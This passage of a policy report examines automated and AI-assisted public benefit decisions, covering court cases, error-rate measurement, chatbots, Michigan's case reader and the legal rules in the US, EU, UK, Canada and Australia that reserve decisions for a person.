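An official at the Australian department wrote in October 2025 that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". On 6 October 2026, the department published information about the part of the algorithm that sets funding levels. The Ombudsman welcomed this but did not yet know whether outsiders would be able to reproduce a result. Two American lawsuits show why reproducibility matters.

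In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home help Medicaid would give disabled and older people. From January 2016, the nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm sorted people into groups with fixed hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could not change or explain the figure.

Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*, sued on behalf of people whose hours the state had cut. The litigation revealed that only about 60 of the more than 280 answers affected the hours. It also revealed that the software had miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. Finding that error required someone to trace real answers through the program and compare the result with the design, because a general description of the method would not have shown it.

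In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. A trial judge blocked the formula in 2018. Both rulings were based on the state's failure to tell the public properly what it was changing, so they did not decide how accurate such a formula has to be. Arkansas replaced it in 2019 with a new assessment and a table of tasks. State nurses now set the hours, using a range of minutes for each task, such as bathing. The ranges limit how much nurses' decisions can differ but still allow more time for someone who takes longer to wash. People who lost care under the new system later sued over inadequate notices.

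Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The people affected brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court made the state hand it over. The formula's designers had discarded about two-thirds of the past records as incomplete or hard to believe and built the formula on the rest.

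In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho's formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. Participants could appeal, but the judge did not consider that enough, partly because people can hardly show what is wrong with a figure if they do not know how the state reached it. Under a settlement, the state agreed to develop a new assessment and budget method with disabled people taking part. Until then, court orders limited the state's power to cut budgets.

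Arkansas could have quickly corrected its code for cerebral palsy, but Idaho had to collect better data and start again. Overriding individual bad results would only have hidden how weak Idaho's formula was.

### What data would settle the Australian argument?

The Australian department cites the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 later ones that it used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. He did not test whether results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong.

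A large trial can still produce too little data on unusual cases. Taylor Fry found that assessors had used each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression with fewer than 3 percent of participants, or at most 660 people. The firm thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests, but it still leaves few cases from which to learn how incontinence combines with, say, dementia and living alone. Assessors also rarely tested memory and thinking until the department reminded them halfway through the trial.

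A better study would have two assessors separately see each of perhaps 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, and the algorithm would process both sets of answers. Two experienced clinicians would then each choose a level for every applicant without knowing the algorithm's result or the other's choice. If the clinicians agreed on only 55 percent of applicants, the government would be right to fear that overrides would make results depend on who assessed the applicant, as they did before. If they agreed on 90 percent and the algorithm often gave those people a different level, its consistency would be a poor reason to forbid overrides, because it would be repeating the same mistakes.

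The study would need extra participants with rare or fast-moving diseases, and extra participants from remote and First Nations communities. The department tells assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests for First Nations people, but assessors can't override the result for them either.

Researchers should also follow what happens to applicants, because clinicians can agree with each other and still be wrong. They could compare applicants who just reached level 4 with those who just missed it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the extra A$8,000. If those who missed it went into hospital or a nursing home much more often, level 3 was probably too little for them. If those who reached it left most of the extra money unspent because they did not need it, the government's worry about over-generous awards would seem justified.

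### Letting assessors disagree

An override helps when assessors correct more wrong results than they spoil right ones. In the symbols of the override-rate formula, where *e* is the share of wrong results and *d* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right results that people change, overrides reduce the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the algorithm gives 80 people in 1,000 the wrong level. Assessors correct 60 percent of those, or 48, but also change 5 percent of the 920 correct results, or 46. The total barely moves. Now suppose a second assessor has to agree before an override takes effect, and approves 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad:

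| Arrangement | Wrong results left | Right results spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Override by one assessor | 32 | 46 | 78 |
| Override with a second opinion | 37 | 14 | 51 |

These rates are invented, and the Australian ones are unknown, but the example shows how both sides can be right. An override can rescue 48 people and still bring back the inconsistency the government wanted to remove. Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. A man with motor neurone disease who is placed three levels too low may end up in hospital, while someone placed one level too high may have a little money left over. Even the single-assessor override could be worthwhile if it mainly caught the most serious errors.

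Aged Care Insite describes the Senate bill as letting assessors override the tool when it has underestimated someone's needs. If assessors can only raise a level, overrides can add to spending, including by mistake, but never reduce it. Letting assessors lower levels too would be fairer to people in the queue, but it would expose older people to cuts by an individual assessor. A sensible compromise is to let an increase begin at once for someone in danger, subject to a second opinion within a month, and to require a second opinion before any reduction.

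Like a caseworker's note on a denial, the assessor's reason should name a fact that a colleague can check, such as "The daughter who showers her starts work on 3 March". The software already asks for a reason, so this would add little cost. Second opinions would cost a little more. If assessors wanted to change 5 percent of 200,000 results a year and each review took an hour, the reviews would require about six full-time staff. By comparison, the government has awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments.

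Assessors' reasons for overriding results are more useful when many are reviewed together. If assessors cite a carer's new job in forty overrides, the assessment probably needs a question about it, after which they would no longer need to override those cases. If one assessor changes 20 percent of results and a colleague with similar clients changes 2 percent, their manager should have a third person review a sample of both assessors' cases, because the manager cannot tell from the rates alone who is right.

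The department would also have to sample results that nobody changed. Each year, an independent clinician could reassess 1,000 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the original level.

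## Are caseworkers more accurate, and what do language models change?

Australia bans overrides partly because of a belief that assessors are less consistent than a formula. To judge such a claim, a government needs to know how often caseworkers get eligibility decisions wrong. Two American programmes, food aid and unemployment insurance, keep unusually detailed records of these errors.

### Wrong payments and poor decisions

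Each month, American states rework the benefits of a sample of households on food aid. The samples add up to about 50,000 files a year, and federal staff recheck roughly half of them, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA: FY25 state payment error rates for SNAP benefits*. The result is the payment error rate:

payment error rate = (dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) / total dollars paid

The rate measures errors by dollar amount, not by the number of households affected. According to the online dashboard *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, Maryland's rate was 13.64 percent in the 2024 fiscal year, combining 8.85 percent in overpayments and 4.79 percent in underpayments. Reviewers disregard small miscalculations, up to $57 in 2025.

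The national payment error rate was 10.62 percent in 2025, slightly below 10.93 percent in 2024. USDA (2025) said the 2024 rate was not a measure of fraud. The rate covers the whole process with a person making the final decision, including errors that caseworkers didn't cause, since a household may misstate its rent or a wage database may be out of date. A new tool therefore has to achieve a lower rate to be an improvement. Some states already do much better than the national rate. Nebraska recorded 5.9 percent, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* (2026), just below the 6 percent limit Congress set.

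Denials appear to have a higher error rate than payments. In *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025), Ho, Martin and colleagues at Stanford University report that the share of food aid denials with substantive or procedural errors rose from 34 percent in 2019 to about 45 percent in 2023. The pandemic probably doesn't explain the rise, because applications grew by only about 10 percent.

Unemployment claims can be harder to decide. The caseworker has to establish whether the worker earned enough and whether the job ended through no fault of their own. If the employer disputes the worker's account, the caseworker has to question one or both sides, which can take weeks.

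Every quarter, federal auditors score a random sample of each state's unemployment decisions out of 100, taking off points for missing facts, misapplied law or a weak written explanation. A decision needs at least 95 points to pass, and each state's target is for 75 percent of its sampled decisions to pass. States met that target 52 percent of the time between 2010 and 2019. New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania met it less than 5 percent of the time.

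A failing score does not always mean that the wrong person got the money, and chance also affects the results. In a small state the sample may be only 60 decisions, half about why the worker left and half about other matters, such as whether the worker is looking for a job. If 80 percent of each kind deserved to pass, the state would reach 75 percent on both halves only about 58 percent of the time. Chance cannot explain a decade of failing scores in New Jersey, Florida or Pennsylvania.

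Speed and quality dropped sharply in 2020, when claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. The share of first payments that arrived within three weeks fell from about 90 percent to nearly 50 percent, and the share of decisions that passed the audit fell from over 80 percent to under 60 percent. Minnesota calculated that it needed about 4,000 staff but had only 1,500. Hiring did not help quickly, because new staff usually train for six to eight weeks and experienced colleagues have to stop deciding claims to teach them. After one round of hiring in California, some tasks took two to five times as long.

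A tool can therefore make many mistakes and still improve on what applicants get now, though this evidence doesn't show that software would have decided the same claims better. Promising human review also does little for applicants if the staff are already months behind.

### New Zealand's unread forms

In March 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began asking people on certain benefits to confirm their circumstances every year. It plans to check about 330,000 people annually and suspends payments to those who do not reply in time. Parliament had hurriedly passed the law behind these checks the year before. By August thousands of people had wrongly lost money, including some who had returned the form on time.

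One mistake was in the law itself. MSD had intended most pensioners to keep their Winter Energy Payment even if they missed the check, but nobody wrote that exception into the statute. The system therefore suspended the payment, which helps with heating bills, for 16,270 people on the state pension or a veteran's pension. In Australia, the software that cancelled job seekers' payments had not kept up with the law. New Zealand's software followed the law exactly, so finding the mistake required comparing the law with the policy MSD had intended.

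An employee noticed the problem and asked about a suspension two days after the payments began on 28 April, according to Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days* (2026). Staff, clients and members of Parliament raised more questions, but MSD kept answering that the system was working as intended. Senior managers did not learn of the full problem until 13 August.

The second mistake was underestimating how many changes staff would have to process. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) explains that officials had expected a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances. About 80 percent did. Only 46 percent of replies came in online, and a software update stopped the emails that told people they had a letter to read, which added to the workload.

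As the forms piled up, MSD suspended payments to people whose replies it had not yet processed. It counted 2,460 people on a main benefit, owed an average of NZ$390, and 11,990 receiving extra help such as a housing supplement, owed an average of NZ$140. Some people were in both groups. MSD's reporting system could not readily identify them, so staff had to search 51,000 files. *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon apologised in late August but stood by an earlier statement to Parliament that no such suspensions had happened, saying it was correct at the time.

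In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, the union for government workers, blames cuts that removed hundreds of MSD staff. MSD blames its forecast. Both could be right, because a workload more than twice the forecast would have strained a full workforce, and the cuts left fewer people to spare. The union also warns that if people can do this much damage with a rushed law, more automation will do worse. That depends on what MSD automates. If the system had kept every payment going until someone had read the reply, as 38 American states can do at Medicaid renewal, the backlog would have caused delays but no suspensions for people who had replied.

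### What Michigan's case reader checks

More states are adopting language models and other AI for benefits work. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model to simplify submitting information for an unemployment claim. Florida has put money in its 2027 budget for an AI system to check food aid eligibility.

Michigan has two tools for food aid. One scans documents such as payslips and enters the figures, which staff can verify. The state has used this kind of scanning for several years. The newer tool, called a case reader, checks each case line by line for discrepancies before the state pays. David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, whereas the tool could scan all of them and pick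 out those most likely to contain a payment error.

The department told Michigan Advance that eligibility staff still make every decision (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past automation failures*, 2026). The case reader runs on Google's Vertex AI, which supports both generative AI and other kinds of machine learning, so it is not necessarily a language model. The department described how it protects applicants' data but gave no accuracy figures. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, asked how well the state had tested the tool.

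Knezek also said that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", but finding fraud is much harder than finding payment errors. Suppose a tool reads 100,000 cases, catches 80 percent of those with a problem and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. If 10,000 cases contain a payment error, it flags 8,000 of them and 9,000 correct cases, so about half its warnings are false. If only 1,000 cases involve fraud, it flags 800 of them and 9,900 cases without fraud, so more than 92 percent of its warnings are false.

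During the pandemic, California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a contractor's software had marked as possibly fraudulent, and later found that 600,000 of them were legitimate. Michigan's design is safer if a flag only prompts a caseworker to look again while the household keeps its benefit. If the payment stops until someone has time to review the case, a wrongly flagged household loses its food money.

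### Drafting decisions and answering questions

In 2024 Nevada's employment agency hired Google to build a tool that uses a language model to read the transcript of an unemployment appeal hearing and draft a ruling, which a human referee checks before it goes out. Dana would reach this stage only after an agency employee had refused her claim. The referee may be the last person to weigh her account against her employer's, and a transcript does not show how either of them came across.

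A fluent draft from a language model could also improve a state's audit scores without improving its decisions, because auditors take off points for poor written reasoning and a model can produce tidy reasoning for either side. The referee, like any other reviewer, should reach a decision before reading the draft.

Agencies tend to advertise speed. Ho and colleagues mention a state that claimed its system had learned the eligibility rules on its own and cleared a huge backlog in a month. An agency could also clear a backlog by refusing every application, so a claim like this should come with a sample of the decisions.

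Chatbots for applicants arrived earlier. By mid-2020 nearly three-quarters of states had launched one to handle questions about Covid-19 and unemployment pay, often using prepared answers to a fixed set of questions. People who phoned instead often got no answer, and callers in Florida and Wyoming reported waiting eight hours or more. In Missouri, food aid applicants who had waited hours to complete a compulsory telephone interview sued, saying the state had then refused them for missing it.

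Generative chatbots can answer questions that nobody anticipated, but they can also make up laws. New York City's business chatbot told landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, which is illegal. It also wrongly told them that they could not evict tenants for not paying rent, so its mistakes did not consistently favour landlords or tenants.

The Stanford researchers audited the capabilities, accuracy and vulnerabilities of all the state benefit chatbots they could identify, and tested the generative ones separately. They found weaknesses in these systems, which had undergone hardly any rigorous evaluation. They also found that chatbots blur the distinction between general information and advice about a person's own claim, which agencies have usually left to civil servants. If a chatbot's bad advice leads Dana to leave out her payslips, her case file won't show why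 they are missing.

Ho and colleagues point to a better approach at the US tax agency, which runs telephone help lines for taxpayers. Over the years, the agency gave help-line staff more automated help and evaluated the service as it did so. This method evaluates the answers callers get from the staff and the machine together, so it would reveal if staff were misusing a good tool or trusting a bad one.

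A benefits agency could copy the idea cheaply by writing 200 realistic questions with agreed answers and having testers put each one to an employee working alone, to the chatbot, and to an employee using the chatbot. If one group answered 85 percent correctly, its true accuracy would probably be between about 80 and 90 percent. Testers should also repeat some questions in different words, because an answer that changes with the phrasing is unreliable even if the first version was right. They should separately count mistakes that could deprive someone of a benefit.

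### When does a model help a caseworker?

Whether a suggestion helps depends on how good the caseworker is without it. Let *m* be the share of the model's suggestions that are right, *R* the caseworker's accuracy after a right suggestion and *W* the accuracy after a wrong one. Overall accuracy is then

*m* × *R* + (1 − *m*) × *W*

The charity caseworkers in Los Angeles got 49 percent of difficult food aid questions right without a chatbot. Suppose a right suggestion from the chatbot would raise that to 75 percent and a wrong one would lower it to 25 percent. The chatbot would then help if it were right more than 48 percent of the time. On easy questions, which caseworkers might answer correctly 95 percent of the time, it could lower their accuracy much more than it could raise it. If a right suggestion raised their accuracy to 98 percent and a wrong one lowered it to 60 percent, the chatbot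 would have to be right more than 92 percent of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy overall.

These figures are invented, except for the 49 percent, but an agency could measure its own by testing caseworkers with and without the model's suggestions, as it would test reviewers. It should then offer the model only for the kinds of question where the suggestions helped. An average over all questions could hide the harm on easy ones, which make up much of the daily work.

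Models may also be weakest where staff most want help. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about keeping some families under supervision for too long. They ran Llama 3.1, a language model, on local computers to protect the families' privacy, and used it to find case notes about each family's agreed goals. The tools could signal progress or a departure from the plan, which might remind a worker of an unfinished task. But the tools missed developments that only someone with social work training would recognise, which were the ones staff wanted early warning of.

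Benefit decisions involve both kinds of work. Finding the gross pay on Dana's payslip is like finding the relevant note. Deciding whether a worker had good reason to leave a job where a supervisor frightened her takes more judgment. Good performance on the first task doesn't show that a model can do the second.

### The error that costs a state nothing

Michigan is spending money to improve accuracy under financial pressure from a 2025 federal law, which makes states pay part of the cost of food aid if their payment error rate is too high. Grocery Dive (2026) reports that from the 2028 fiscal year, which begins in October 2027, states with error rates above 6 percent must pay at least 5 percent of benefits. The share rises to 10 percent at an error rate of 8 percent, and to 15 percent at an error rate of 10 percent or more. A state that pays out $2 billion a year in food aid with a 10 percent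 error rate would owe $300 million.

States can choose their 2025 or 2026 rate for the first bill. Both years are over, so a tool introduced now can affect only later bills. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, says the 2025 rates mostly reflect how states worked before the law passed. It also warns that the rates can fluctuate a lot.

If a state underpays a family by $100, that $100 counts towards its errors, but wrongly refusing the family any payment adds nothing. Faulty refusals are measured separately, but Ho and colleagues note that states face no penalty for persistently bad results on that measure.

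Suppose 1,000 households qualify for an average of $300 a month. In 800 of them, income is steady, and errors large enough to count average $10 a household. The other 200 have irregular wages, and errors among those who are paid average $120. At first the state wrongly refuses 20 of these 200. It then buys a tool that flags irregular wages. Staff could demand more documents from the flagged households and refuse any that fail to produce them, which would raise wrongful refusals to 140. Or they could phone those households and correct the figures, which would cut the average error to $50 and wrongful refusals to 10.

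| | No tool | Flags lead to refusals | Flags lead to corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly refused | 20 | 140 | 10 |
| Benefits paid each month | $294,000 | $258,000 | $297,000 |
| Overpaid or underpaid | $29,600 | $15,200 | $17,500 |
| Official error rate | 10.1% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Rate including wrongful refusals | 11.9% | 19.1% | 6.8% |

The last row adds $300 for every household wrongly refused and divides by the $300,000 that all 1,000 households should have received. Both uses of the tool bring the official rate below 6 percent and save the state its 15 percent share, about $44,000 a month. Refusing households costs the state less than the other use, because a case can be closed over a missing document without a telephone call. Managers who reward whatever lowers the official rate may therefore end up with wrongful refusals, even if no official wants them.

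Dedyaev describes a similar pattern in six American welfare systems. He argues that budget pressure pushes such systems towards policing recipients, because officials can count the money they save within a year but can't easily count the hardship they prevent. Reversing course takes much more effort. Michigan switched on MiDAS with one administrative decision, but undoing the damage took nine years and a settlement. Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme is designed with the opposite risk, so the government bears the cost of a wrong prediction. Six selected cases cannot show how common the drift towards policing is, but the conditions for it now exist in food aid, where Congress has attached financial penalties to wrong payments but not to wrongful refusals.

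Michigan could show whether its own tool tends to help or hurt applicants by publishing how many flags end in a higher benefit, a lower one, a refusal or no change. It could also use the case reader to check proposed refusals and have a caseworker review any that seem doubtful. This would require little change to the software, but under the current formula each refusal reversed this way would add a payment that could later count as an error.

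## Which decisions does the law reserve for a person?

The food aid penalties give a state little reason to recheck a refusal, so applicants depend on other laws to get one rechecked. Few of those laws forbid software from deciding. Most instead give the person affected a way to reach a human, sometimes before payments stop and sometimes only afterwards. The laws also differ on whether they cover approvals and on how much the human has to do.

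### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how the city ended welfare payments. The city gave seven days' notice and let people object in writing, but they could get a hearing only after the payments had stopped. The US Supreme Court held that this violated due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow a fair procedure before taking someone's property. The Court reasoned that a family wrongly cut off has nothing to live on while it contests the decision.

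The city therefore had to offer a hearing first. At the hearing, the recipient can speak, bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The official in charge must not have taken part in the original decision, must rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and must give reasons. Few later rules describe the human role in this much detail.

But the hearing takes place only if someone asks for it. Software can still make the first decision, and no person has to review it unless someone objects. Medicaid's current rules work this way. A state must normally send notice at least ten days before ending coverage, and coverage continues if the person appeals before the end date. If Dana mistakes the notice for junk mail and doesn't appeal in time, her coverage ends.

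The Supreme Court has never settled whether the Constitution also protects people applying for the first time. Lower courts have generally held that it does when the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions.

Six years after *Goldberg*, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to end disability benefits without a prior hearing, since the recipient could have one later. The Court weighed three factors: how much the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrong decision and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interests, including cost. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and the Court thought doctors' reports left less room for error than disputes about a witness's honesty.

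Judges weigh these factors without calculating anything, but a rough formula shows how they interact. An extra safeguard is worth having if

(*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *H* > *C*

where *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the shares of decisions that are wrong without and with the safeguard, *H* is the harm from a wrong decision and *C* is the cost of the safeguard per case. Suppose a telephone call before ending a benefit costs $20, and a wrongful termination costs a family $900. If the call cuts wrongful terminations from 8 percent to 3 percent, it prevents $45 of harm per case. If it cuts them from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it prevents only $4.50.

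### Should due process require a measured error rate?

An agency that has never measured its errors cannot tell which of those situations it is in. Ho and colleagues argue that it therefore cannot apply the *Mathews* test properly, and that adopting AI for benefit decisions without evaluating it is probably unconstitutional. They want agencies to compare the new system with the existing human process, because a 10 percent error rate could be better or far worse than the current one.

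The *Mathews* Court had figures showing that officials reversed between 3.3 and 58.6 percent of decisions, depending on which ones were counted, but it remarked that bare statistics rarely show whether a process is fair. The Court was right to distrust appeal figures, which leave out everyone who does not appeal. Checking a random sample of all decisions by hand would avoid this problem, so the Court's caution is not an argument against the kind of evaluation that Ho and colleagues propose.

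Their proposal still goes further than the courts have. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the main cases have not created a duty to test whole systems. A federal class action over MiDAS, Michigan's fraud software, shrank to four people because the claimants' losses differed too much for the court to treat them as a group. In 2023 an appeals court held that the supervisors they had sued were immune, since no earlier case had clearly established that such notices and appeals were inadequate. The argument was mostly about the wording of letters and hardly addressed how the agency should have designed or tested the software.

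Two other cases came closer to reserving decisions for a person. A federal judge rejected Idaho's care formula partly because it was unreliable. In 2024, another ordered monitoring of Missouri's food aid agency, including how promptly it answered calls and offered interviews. Missouri's failures came from understaffed offices, so an agency can violate due process without automation.

Hearings also serve purposes other than accuracy. Ho and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who criticised the *Mathews* test for neglecting dignity and trust. A system that makes few errors could still leave Ray, who looks after his mother, with nobody to tell about her.

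### When a public employee must decide

Some American rules require the decision to be made by merit staff, meaning employees hired on merit. In the 1930s, unemployment payments ran weeks late in some states that had filled their offices with political appointees. Congress made states hire staff on merit in 1939 and extended a similar requirement to food aid in 1977.

For food aid, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service lists the tasks that merit staff must do, including interviews, decisions on eligibility (approvals as well as refusals) and amounts, and changes to a person's case. A 2023 study for the agency concluded that a merit employee must make the final decision on every case and that software may only prepare the file. Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation does not contain the words "final decision".

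The rules for unemployment pay contradict each other. A 2012 federal handbook accepted automated decisions on some questions, such as whether a claimant was looking for work, as long as the facts could lead to only one conclusion. A state that followed the handbook could automate whole categories of claims. In January 2021, a Labor Department letter barred automated findings of fraud or overpayment. It also reserved for merit staff the analysis of facts, the decision and even advice to a claimant about eligibility, so a state that followed it strictly could hardly use a chatbot.

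The requirement to use public employees has weakened since then. The Office of Personnel Management's *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025) reversed guidance from the year before and lets states use contractors unless another law or regulation forbids it. Another law does set staffing requirements for food aid. In May 2026, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) announced a review of how that law fits with the new guidance. It also invited states to apply in the meantime to test using staff who are not public employees.

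Congress may loosen the rule too. A bill that the House passed in April would let states use other staff when they were short of workers, when applications surged or when their payment error rate was 6 percent or higher, according to APHSA's *2026 Proposed Farm Bill* (2026). Since the national rate is above 10 percent, the last condition alone would cover many states. Committee leaders from both chambers unveiled a compromise on 6 December, but neither chamber has passed it. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) contains a section headed "Staffing flexibility demonstration project", which suggests a trial instead of a general permission. The compromise would also postpone states' charges for payment errors until fiscal year 2030, according to Higham's *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026).

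FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, opposes the change. It argues that outsourcing these decisions has led to wrong payments and backlogs, and that staff shortages come from underfunding, not from the merit system. Ho and colleagues reply in effect that merit staff don't guarantee quality either, since many food aid denials contain errors. They also criticise the idea that a merit employee need only make the final decision, because they think this turns the employee into an auditor of finished results and relieves the agency of pressure to understand its software. They would rather have merit staff help design and test the system.

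Indiana's experience supports FRAC's worry about contractors, but the rule concerns who employs the decision-maker and does not ensure that this person has the payslips or the time to read them.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The ban applies to any software, however simple, and before any harm occurs. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards.

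Benefit agencies rely mainly on the GDPR's exception for automated decisions authorised by law. Germany's social code lets software issue a decision alone when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must still consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, lets software apply a discretionary condition only when the outcome is beyond doubt.

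The Norwegian rule resembles the American handbook's "only one conclusion" test. Both reserve decisions that require discretion for a person, which makes sense when the danger is that a program will oversimplify a judgment about someone's life. This is less useful when the facts are wrong. Dana's wage record, for example, seemed to leave no room for doubt, but it was outdated.

An agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person merely sign off on an automated decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result.

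In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the bank could still have said that it had not calculated the score, and the woman would have had no effective protection.

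The case concerned a private contract, but the reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose staff nearly always follow a score. It would probably cover Poland's job centre profiles, because clerks rarely changed them. The Dutch childcare model is less clear, because its score led to an investigation and staff decided what happened next. A court would have to decide whether the investigation itself affected people seriously enough.

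Proving heavy reliance is difficult too, since a low override rate does not establish it. Tests with planted errors would be better evidence.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The main change would make it easier to automate decisions needed for a contract, so it would matter more to banks than to benefit agencies.

### Why simple rules engines mostly escape the AI Act

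The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services". *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) uses this as the legal basis for an aid allocation system that may queue cases for a person but may never reject anyone. The Act is less strict, as it covers AI used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits and allows all of these uses with oversight.

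Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. Overseers do not have to approve each benefit decision, so a human on the loop can be enough.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The original Act gave systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

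Even then, the Act will not cover many eligibility systems. It defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce a result, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that compares Dana's income with a fixed limit is therefore not AI under the Act, and Robodebt's averaging would not have been either. But the Commission's guidelines do include some systems that reason from encoded expert knowledge, so a complex engine that searches dozens of routes to coverage might qualify.

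Nobody may override the funding level set by Australia's aged-care tool. If the Act applied to a similar European system, that restriction would conflict with the oversight duty. But the Australian tool uses rules, and whether the Act would apply to a system like it could depend on how much of the formula came from data.

Another exception covers AI that does a narrow procedural or preparatory task without profiling people. A tool that only copies figures from payslips could qualify, though a misread digit can cause someone to lose a benefit.

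### Decide first, review on request

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to make important decisions by software alone if they tell the person affected and let them comment, challenge the result and have a human intervene. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they affect disability benefits. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

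The change is smaller for benefits than for business. A British law of 1998 already allowed a computer to decide social security claims if an official was responsible for operating it. A similar Australian provision, in place since 1999, treats a computer's decision as the department head's own. In both countries, the official responsible for the computer does not have to look at the case.

The British safeguards also tend to take effect after the harm is done. If software alone suspends child benefit because it cannot find a record of a return flight, the parent can insist that a person review the decision, but the payment has already stopped. Notice before a suspension, which HMRC eventually promised, protects the family better than a right to human intervention afterwards.

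### More people where more is at stake

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers rules-based software as well as machine learning. Before using a system, a department answers a published questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must take part at set points and make the final decision.

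This approach avoids the AI Act's problem with simple rules engines, because the level depends mainly on consequences. The directive, which the government revised in June 2025, also requires departments to test for bias before launch and monitor results afterwards. Testing and monitoring are closer to what Ho and colleagues want than a requirement for human approval alone.

One weakness of the directive is that the department scores its own system and may underestimate the harm from a mistake it can later reverse. An office that will eventually send unemployment pay sees a two-week delay as temporary, but a tenant may have lost a home by then. The final human decision at the upper levels can also become a formality. The directive also does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

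### Being told how the decision was made

Australia's general reforms after Robodebt have so far concentrated on disclosure. The Royal Commission called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies the personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The rule covers decisions to grant a benefit as well as to refuse one, but it does not require a person to check them. The government has promised that a person will make the decision before a penalty, but only for job seekers.

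In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim.

People who receive an explanation may still be unable to challenge the result. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries. Of the disputes that had ended, challengers won or obtained a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Stewart coded the cases alone and warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court, so it does not show that access caused the victories.

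Even so, Stewart's proposal to let people rerun their own case with one fact changed is practical. If Dana could replace $2,900 with $1,500 and see the refusal become an approval, she would know which document to send without needing to see the code.

### Which rules cover approvals?

| Rule | When a person is involved | Approvals covered? | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US due process | Often before a benefit ends, if the recipient asks | No | Hear the evidence, decide independently, give reasons |
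| US merit staff rule for food aid | Before each decision | Yes | Make the decision |
| GDPR Article 22 | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | Yes | Consider the relevant data, with power to change the result |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | While the system is in use | Yes | Understand the system and be able to override it |
| UK rules | Usually afterwards, on request | Yes | Intervene if the person asks |
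| Canadian directive | Before the decision, at the upper two levels | Yes | Make the final decision |
| Australian privacy rule | Not required | Yes, for disclosure | Nothing |
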